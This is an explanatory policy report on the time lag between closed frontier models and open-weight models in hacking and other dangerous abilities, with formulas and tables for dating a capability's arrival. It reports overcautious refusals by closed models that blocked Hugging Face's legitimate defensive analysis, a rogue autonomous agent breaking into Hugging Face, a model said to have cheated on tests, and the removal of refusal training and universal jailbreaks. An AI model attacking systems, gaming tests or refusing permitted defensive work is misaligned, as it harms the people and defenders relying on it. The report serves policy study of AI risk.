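# When a dangerous AI capability counts as having arrived: closed models with safeguards, open models without them, and the warning time between

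## What is the warning window between closed and open models?

A few large developers have usually been the first to build AI models with a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or at helping someone make a pathogen. Most of them keep their best models on their own machines, where outsiders work under the developer's rules. Some months later, another developer publishes a model of roughly similar ability for anyone to download. The warning window is the time this gives software makers, hospitals, governments and others to prepare. It opens when they learn of the capability or get to use it themselves, and it closes when misusers (people who want the capability for harm, from lone novices to well-funded gangs) can use it too.

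### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The final weights hold what the model has learned. Training is the expensive part, so anyone who obtains the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it.

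The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send requests through a website or their own software, the developer's servers run the model, and customers receive only the answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, inspect it and train it further. Strictly, "open source" means more than open weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough. Licence terms are also a weak substitute for control. The same report cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

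*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both open and closed models, lists what a closed developer can do after release. It can detect and disrupt misuse, improve its safeguards as people find holes in them, control access, and withdraw the model. Releasing the weights permanently removes these options. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not roll back in the same way and which people were downloading over 3 million times a month at the time.

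The line between closed and open models is a little blurred in practice. Some developers of closed models let customers train a model further through the service, which gives customers a way to tamper with it. Anyone who steals a closed model's weights has, in effect, an open model. Developers of open-weight models can also delay publishing the weights. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, reviewed its GLM-5.3 for security and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026.

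### The layers of safeguards

Developers use several safeguards to keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. Some are built into the weights and are copied with them. Others run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so copying the weights doesn't copy them.

The earliest safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training text, which leaves less for someone who later downloads the weights to unlock. Casper and colleagues count this filtering among the more durable protections for open-weight models, though the results they collect are mixed. Several teams used it to greatly reduce a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, while one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. Nobody knows yet how well filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use largely the same knowledge.

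Some Chinese developers have gone further and weakened the model itself, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba instead withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Weakening a model affects every downloaded copy, but the effect may not last. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can only hope to make this burdensome.

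Most users have encountered refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the model's weights, and AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warns that ordinary changes, such as further training or compression to make the file smaller, can also unintentionally weaken a model's protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already altered to stop them refusing, so a misuser doesn't have to do the work again.

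The remaining layers depend on the developer running the model. A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer can publish it along with the weights, but the person who runs the model decides whether to use it. Account monitoring, identity checks and bans only work when people use the model through the developer. The same is true of vetted access, in which only approved users get the model or its less restricted version. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses vetted access for Mythos Preview, which it has kept out of general release and offers to selected organisations for defensive security work. Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer enforce any of these safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA stress that openness alone does not determine how risky a system is, and they advise companies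 that run open-weight models for their own staff to build their own filters. Those filters protect the company and its users, but they don't stop someone else from misusing another copy.

### One request, put to both

Suppose a person with some programming skill asks a closed model for an exploit, a working program that uses a software flaw to take control of a system or read its data, and the target is a common mail server. The model has been trained to refuse such requests. If clever wording gets past that training, a classifier may still block the request or the answer, and the attempt leaves a record under an account that the developer can close. These safeguards do fail, but when a trick works, the developer can study it and block it for every user at once, and the person has to start again.

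If the same request goes to a downloaded copy that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses, the only limit on the answer is what the model can do. The developer can't see the request and has no account to close, and any correction it publishes later reaches only those who choose to install it. For anyone who has to prepare, the arrival of a capability in a downloadable file is therefore a very different event from its arrival in a guarded service, even when the two models score alike on a test.

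In July 2026, safeguards on closed models hindered a defender responding to a real attack. An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and they first tried leading American models through the developers' commercial services. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* attributes the models' refusals to their inability to tell a defender from an attacker. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed security questions to an older model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had protections meant to block such work. Hugging Face then completed the analysis by running Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. In its disclosure, quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the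 company advised defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, partly to avoid "guardrail lockout" and partly to keep stolen credentials and attack data in house. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its vetted access programme.

Keeping data in house is one of several benefits of open weights. Users can adapt the model to a special task and pay only for computing. No provider can change or retire the version they depend on. Some safety research also needs access to the weights; Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's R1 let independent teams study a model close to the frontier. Nobody has measured the monetary value of these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI and had to infer its value from work on open science and open-source software, which seems reasonable but is still a guess.

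### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning behind the window predates current models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) formalized it, building on an earlier paper about training data by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe. Its argument starts from the falling cost of training a model to a fixed standard. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

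In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware turns the money into a quantity of computation, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn the computation into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As chips and algorithms improve, the same *i* yields a higher *p* each year, which they call the performance effect. A fixed *p* also needs a smaller *i* each year, which they call the access effect.

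Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The developer with the most money reaches that level first. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later without increasing its budget, and an individual reaches it later still. By then the richest developer has stronger capabilities, which it may be able to use for defence. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the first developer reaching the capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They want governments and developers to use this time for regulation and defences.

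Publishing weights cuts this sequence short. The individual no longer has to wait until they can afford training, because someone richer has already paid for it. Pilz and colleagues describe the resulting spread as immediate and irreversible. The length of the window therefore depends on the price of chips and on a decision by whichever capable developer is most willing to publish. They also caution that developers may miss a dangerous ability in their own model, which outsiders could then discover after release. They add that in some fields, especially biology, a stronger model may not help much against harm done with a weaker one.

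In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) shifted the emphasis from the spread of AI capabilities to preparing for it. They argue that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that society should also work on reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, combined these two ideas in 2025 under the name "adaptation buffers". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep misusable models out of the wrong hands by tracking chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. She agrees about the danger but objects that a ban on a fixed capability has to become more invasive as the capability gets cheaper, as if a bomb needed less uranium each year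 until the authorities had to watch everyone with a plot of land. She would treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as a limited time for building resilience, with measures such as screening DNA orders or helping the operators of critical infrastructure. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. The buffer grows if open releases come later or if people forecast a capability earlier. She concedes that it may still be too short, particularly if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

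AISI's July 2026 version is narrower and more practical. AISI says the gap between open and closed models matters partly because it gives defenders "preparation time". Those who can already use the strongest closed models get a chance to act before similar abilities may turn up in models that lack such protections. AISI put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for the research group Epoch AI. This window covers only defenders with access to those closed systems. Also in July 2026, Hugging Face, clearly a defender, could not get the leading closed models to do its work.

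Not everyone thinks the window matters much. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's restricted release in April 2026, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the fallout could be severe. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if the Mythos weights had got out in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached that level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of change. On this view, the end of the window speeds up an existing trend rather than causing a sudden break. After a rush of critical software flaws in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. A few weeks of public reports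 are weak evidence either way, since victims are often slow to notice a break-in and slower to announce it.

Sources also differ on when the window opens. Toner counts from a clear forecast, which may come before any model has the capability. AISI's wording ties the opening to defenders being able to use the closed systems. Pilz and colleagues mostly count from the developer's discovery of the capability, but in their conclusion they count from its disclosure. If a developer finds a capability in March, announces it in May and lets defenders use it in June, and an open-weight model matches it in November, the warning is eight months from discovery, six from disclosure or five from defenders' access.

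## Which date counts as a capability's arrival?

The end of the window is at least as hard to date as its beginning, because one gang may be able to use a capability months before another can. Dating either end first requires defining the capability exactly.

### Fixing the capability

Here, a model has a capability if it passes a stated test, at a stated reliability and for no more than a stated cost. "Good at hacking" has no arrival date, since people will disagree about which model was the first to be good. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives most of what this definition requires. It found that GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The test is building an exploit from a published fix, and the cost is about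 $1,000. The finding lacks a reliability, which would be the share of fixes for which this works.

The definition of the capability also has to stay the same while the models change. Toner separates policies that aim at the frontier, meaning whatever the best systems are at the moment, from policies that aim at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Only a fixed level can have an arrival date, and it should be defined narrowly. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a preprint that models how long restrictions on a model delay different groups, points out that one model may be an adequate substitute for another in finding software flaws but not in carrying out a whole intrusion.

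### Six candidate dates

Six events could count as a capability's arrival. There seems to be no agreed list, and this report uses its own ordering, given below, to distinguish the dates.

1. The internal date, when the capability first exists inside a developer.
2. The vetted date, when approved outsiders get it.
3. The public date, when anyone can use the model, but behind safeguards.
4. The bypass date, when a given misuser gets the capability from the closed model in spite of the safeguards.
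5. The open-weight date, when someone publishes a model that has the capability once a user removes its safeguards.
6. The operating date, when that misuser can afford and run such a model.

The internal, vetted, public and open-weight dates are the same for everyone, but the bypass and operating dates vary by misuser. Commey recommends recording four milestones for each model: its announcement, its availability through the developer's service, the availability of its weights, and its deployment by a particular actor. These milestones are similar to the dates listed here, but they start with the announcement, by which time the developer may have had the capability for months.

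Outsiders can seldom observe the internal date. Even the developer may learn it late, since a model can have an ability that nobody has tested for. The date still matters for harm that a model can cause without anyone misusing it. For example, Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face identified the main driver as a research model that existed only inside OpenAI.

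The vetted date begins the head start that Anthropic wanted to give defenders. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Developers of open-weight models can arrange a vetted date too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks.

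On the public date, customers may get much less than the model can do. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the hacking ability of closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, though the public versions have them on. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So a model may pass a hacking test for evaluators on its release day while customers get only refusals. A developer can also withdraw a model after its public date. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide after Washington decided to block foreign access to it, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2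 gain ground*.

The bypass date may come soon after the public date. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a bypass may work only until the developer fixes the weakness.

An open-weight release can't be undone, and some developers include few safeguards for users to remove. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Mistral, a French developer, published some of its weights without safeguards so that users could develop their own moderation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues use the open-weight date when they say of models comparable to Mythos Preview that "those models have now arrived". They mean GLM-5.3, whose safeguards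 failed against their simulated attackers between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the contrast, but the choice of date is reasonable for the misusers it worries about.

People may be able to download a model long before they can run it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) estimated that using a finished model costs far less than the tens of millions of dollars needed to create one, but even that can be too much for a small gang. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening its hosted service, and recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Toner thinks that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later, but that is still a long time compared with a public lag of several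 months.

The dates can also coincide or come in a different order. Commey notes that developers released the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced the models, whereas OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. If the developer of an open-weight model reaches a capability first and releases the weights immediately, the vetted, public and open-weight dates are the same, and defenders learn of the capability on the same day as everyone else.

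### Arrival for one misuser

A capability arrives for a given misuser on the earlier of two dates. One is the date on which the closed model's safeguards fail against them. The other is the date on which someone releases an open-weight model with the capability, plus the time this misuser takes to alter it and set it up. Setting up includes finding the money, the hardware and anyone needed to operate it. For a misuser *m*,

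*A*ₘ = min(*B*ₘ, *O* + *s*ₘ),

where *A*ₘ is the arrival, *B*ₘ the bypass date, *O* the open-weight date and *s*ₘ the time for altering and setting up. The warning window is then

*W*ₘ = *A*ₘ − *D*,

where *D* is the date on which defenders learned of the capability or got access to it. A figure for the window has to name which of the two it counts from.

The safeguards fail in this sense only if the misuser gets the capability at the reliability and cost that define it. One harmful answer that gets past a classifier before the account is banned doesn't count. If the safeguards never fail against a particular misuser, *B*ₘ doesn't apply and open-weight models are the only route left.

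Commey's model has the same structure with more routes. An adversary may develop a model independently, steal weights, buy access through an intermediary, use a foreign release, or distil a hosted model, which means training a new model on its answers. The adversary's date is the earliest across all routes, *T*ᵢ = minⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ, where *i* is the actor and *j* the route. After an open release, it takes further time before the adversary can use the weights effectively. The two-route definition is enough for most criminals, but for a government that can steal weights, the minimum needs a third term for theft.

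Either version requires a description of the misuser. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers profile possible attackers before releasing open weights. Such a profile would supply most of the formula's inputs, including the attackers' skill, money and patience.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer's internal model first passes the test in month 0. Vetted defenders get it in month 2, and the public gets it with safeguards in month 4. Another developer publishes an open-weight model that passes in month 8, and a competent misuser needs a quarter of a month to alter it and set it up.

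The closed developer's lead over open weights is 8 months. The public lag, from month 4 to month 8, is 4 months. For a misuser who can't get past the safeguards, the capability arrives at month 8.25 (8 + 0.25), which is 6.25 months after the vetted date of month 2. The 8-, 4- and 6.25-month figures are all correct, and a newspaper could call any of them "the gap".

The example could also include a skilled group that defeats the closed model's safeguards in month 5 and a poorer group that needs four months after the open release to find hardware.

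| Misuser | Closed model's safeguards fail | Open-weight route ready | Arrival | Window from month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, can't bypass safeguards | never | 8.25 | 8.25 | 6.25 months |
| Skilled group | 5 | 8.25 | 5 | 3 months |
| Poorer group, can't bypass safeguards | never | 12 | 12 | 10 months |

A single window for everyone would therefore mislead most of the people who rely on it. The window also depends on the defender. A hospital outside the vetted programme that first gets the model in month 4 has 4.25 months before the competent misuser gets the capability, and one month before the skilled group does. If the hospital's work triggers the public model's refusals, as Hugging Face's did, it may have no useful access even then.

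Suppose the second developer holds back its weights until month 14. The competent misuser now arrives at 14.25 and the window grows to 12.25 months. The skilled group still arrives in month 5, with a window of 3 months, because it already has the capability by another route. If instead the open release date stays the same and the closed developer strengthens its safeguards to hold until month 11, the skilled group downloads the open model and arrives at 8.25. Strengthening safeguards or delaying the open release therefore helps only until the other route is available. Commey argues more generally that restriction delays only actors who lack another route, and considers a state that already holds an equivalent model. Keeping the closed model restricted takes nothing away from that state and may deprive defenders of a tool, so only the misuse it prevents by others can justify it.

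If the developer had the capability internally in month −4, its lead over open weights would be 12 months, but every window in the table would stay the same because defenders would still hear nothing until month 2. A public warning in month 0 would change the windows, making the window from learning 8.25 months against the competent misuser and 5 months against the skilled group. Real developers do have models for some time before releasing them, and whether that delay helps anyone depends on who hears about the model during it.

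Hearing about a capability is less useful than having access to it, though. People with access to Mythos Preview could use it to search their own software for flaws, while people who only read the announcement could update their systems faster and plan for trouble. Toner, who starts the window at a clear forecast, judged in 2025 that it had already opened for helping novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so.

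A long window may also be a poor one. Protection counts only when someone has installed it, so Commey asks how likely it is that defenders deploy before an adversary acquires a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the yearly rate at which selected defenders deploy, *λ* the yearly rate at which the adversary finds a substitute, and *τ* the length of the exclusive access in years. If both times follow exponential distributions, the probability is

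*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*)).

With *μ* = 0.5, a typical defender needs two years, and with *λ* = 4, the adversary needs three months on average. A one-year head start then succeeds with a probability of about 11%, and an endless one would barely do better, since the upper limit is 1/9. Commey chose these numbers as an illustration, and the model assumes that actors acquire substitutes independently, which is false when one open release reaches many of them on the same day. But slow defenders are a real problem. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

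Attackers need time after arrival, too. Lambert uses the example of Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, which works when someone visits a malicious website, so the attacker still has to set up the site and get victims to it. The first serious attack will therefore tend to come after *A*ₘ, and defenders who count the window as ending at arrival are being a little cautious.

### How the test moves every date

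Every date in the list depends on the test, and a model may pass one reasonable test of a skill but fail another. CAISI gave several models two hacking benchmarks. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform for hackers. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, 70.5% to 65.6%, but lower on ExploitBench, 40.7% to 57.2%. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on CTF-Archive and 21.4% on ExploitBench. If the pass mark is 35%, open-weight models had reached it on CTF-Archive by GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, but not yet on ExploitBench.

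The gaps between dates also depend on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks, but was nearly 7 months behind on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months on its general index of ability, while Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones.

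Misusers may not need a model that scores high on any of these. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a private assistant with moderate skill across many tasks could transform it. If he is right, a test that requires Mythos Preview's level of skill gives too late a date for ordinary criminals, who would already benefit from a weaker model.

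The arrival date depends just as much on the required reliability. Suppose a model builds a working exploit in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent. In twenty attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. At $50 an attempt, a success costs $500 on average. Someone working on their own copy of a program can check each result and try again, so for them the capability has arrived at a reliability of 10%, long before the model could pass a test that requires 50%. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the target, so the attacker needs a reliability closer to 50%. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the date of a pass there is probably too early for attacks on well-defended organisations.

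AISI allowed each model five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. More generous limits would let some models pass sooner. When AISI tried a limit of 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones, which suggests that the lag between closed and open models depends less on such choices than the arrival dates do. Results also depend on how skillfully the tester uses the model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the capability when someone uses it more skillfully.

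Setting a cost limit can reverse the order of the dates. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Without a limit, the closed model, Opus 4.6, had the capability in February 2026 and the open one, GLM-5.2, in June. With a limit of $10 a task, Opus 4.6 is over budget on average, so GLM-5.2 becomes the first of the two to pass. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and a misuser running a downloaded copy would pay something different. A rich misuser would ignore the limit, but for a poor one the cheaper model may be the first that counts.

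## What do the published estimates of the lag compare?

The published estimates of the lag mostly compare test scores and release dates, and leave out prices and misusers. An evaluator tests an open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and subtracts the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level.

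This figure doesn't show how much better the best closed model was. When GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Fable 5 had a score of 60 on the same index, 9 points higher. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the open and closed lines, and the score gap is the vertical distance.

Neither distance shows when open-weight models will match the abilities they still lack. The lag is estimated only from matches that have already happened, so it tends to be too short, because abilities that take longer to match are more likely to be missing. The score gap includes the unmatched abilities, but it is measured in points, and converting those into months requires a guess about how fast open-weight models will improve. For an unmatched ability, the evaluator knows only the minimum lag. If a closed model first showed the ability three months ago, the lag is at least three months.

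In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They rated it "significantly below" the newest closed models but did not give a lag in months (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it on 20 of the flaws on average.

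So in July the lag for that last ability had no upper limit. Then in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so on this test the lag was about four months.

### Epoch AI's general index

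The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to match closed models at each score that both had reached since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, which its headline gave as 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1 405B was for a time level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

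Epoch AI changed its procedure for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available, found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since that date. The average lag was four months.

The new procedure counts from a different date, so it can give a different lag for the same releases. Suppose a closed model comes out in month 0, a clearly better closed model in month 3, and an open-weight model that matches the older one in month 5. Subtracting release dates gives a lag of 5 months. Epoch AI's wording suggests counting from the last day the older model still led, which gives 2 months on the day of the open release. The lag then grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. If that happens in month 7, the average lag between months 5 and 7 is 3 months.

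The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them. When it required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The lenient rule can also shorten the lag when a model has few test results, because its wide margin of error makes it harder to show that the closed model is better.

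Epoch AI notes that its four-month estimate is slightly longer than its earlier one. This is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because the procedure and the period both changed, and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

The vertical gap in May was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. If open-weight developers improved at the same pace, they would need about that long to reach May's best closed models, roughly twice the four-month lag. The two figures measure different things, and someone preparing for the abilities of today's best model would do better to use the longer one, if they trust the assumed pace.

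### Estimates for hacking

AISI based its estimate on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little experience in security, and the hardest 8 usually take a specialist with more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty, which puts its lag on these tasks at four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

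On the simulated company network, AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, although AISI's summary applies the range of 4 to 7 months to both open-weight models.

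AISI contrasts this range with a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The older figure comes from internal tests that AISI had not published, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the gap narrowed as much as it appears to have. AISI also warns that the recent result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

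CAISI combines different benchmarks with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If model *i* has ability *θ*ᵢ and task *j* has difficulty *δ*ⱼ, the model solves the task with probability

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then plots each model by ability and release date. A model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 400-point gain would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. CAISI can then look for a closed model with the same ability. GLM-5.2's closest match for hacking was Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its closest match for overall ability was GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

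The method lets CAISI compare models that took slightly different tests, but it assumes that ability is a single quantity. A model that is good at short puzzles and poor at long attacks gets a score in between, which describes neither skill well. The institutes could use only ExploitBench for Kimi K3, so the model's place on the chart had a wider margin of error than the other models'.

Other estimates fall in the same broad range. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind on overall ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452: Scaling laws for cyberwar*, summarises a study that measured hacking ability by how long an expert would need for the tasks a model can do. Ten professional hackers helped to calibrate the time estimates. The best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. The study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai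 model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

The estimates for GLM-5.3 disagree. Barry's October 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, which uses an index of hacking ability, is 6 to 7 months, while CAISI's is about 4. Z.ai launched the model in mid-August, so a 4-month lag matches it to closed models from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a lag of 6 to 7 months matches it to those from January or February. The disagreement may depend on whether GLM-5.3 had matched the big jump that closed models made that spring. Closed models improve in steps, so a small difference in score near a large step can change the estimated lag by months.

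Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives no lag in months, but its results help compare the models. Its CyScenarioBench consists of attacks with many dependent stages, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 solved none of them, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did better. GLM-5.2 had comparable technical depth on short, well-defined tasks, so Irregular concluded that its weakness was sustaining a long attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was better at this but produced no verified solution on the company's harder FrontierCyber tasks.

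*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2. Eight months separate GPT-5.2 from GLM-5.3, so the lag on these long attacks could be anything up to about eight months.

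### Why one model has several lags

GLM-5.2 has had more of these comparisons than most models, and its lag ranges from just over three months to more than six.

| Evaluator | Test | Closest closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index of general ability | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | about 4 months |
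| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks combined | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI | 15 benchmarks of overall ability combined | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated company network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| Irregular | Attacks with many stages | None; GPT-5.2 (December 2025) did better | more than 6 months |

Most of the spread probably comes from differences in the skill tested. The two tests with the longest attacks give two of the longest lags, while the short hacking tasks give a lag of about four months. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the network because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not keep a long plan going. This matters for the warning window because a skilled human planner could supply the plan and leave the separate steps to the model. For that person, the four-month lag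 may be the relevant one.

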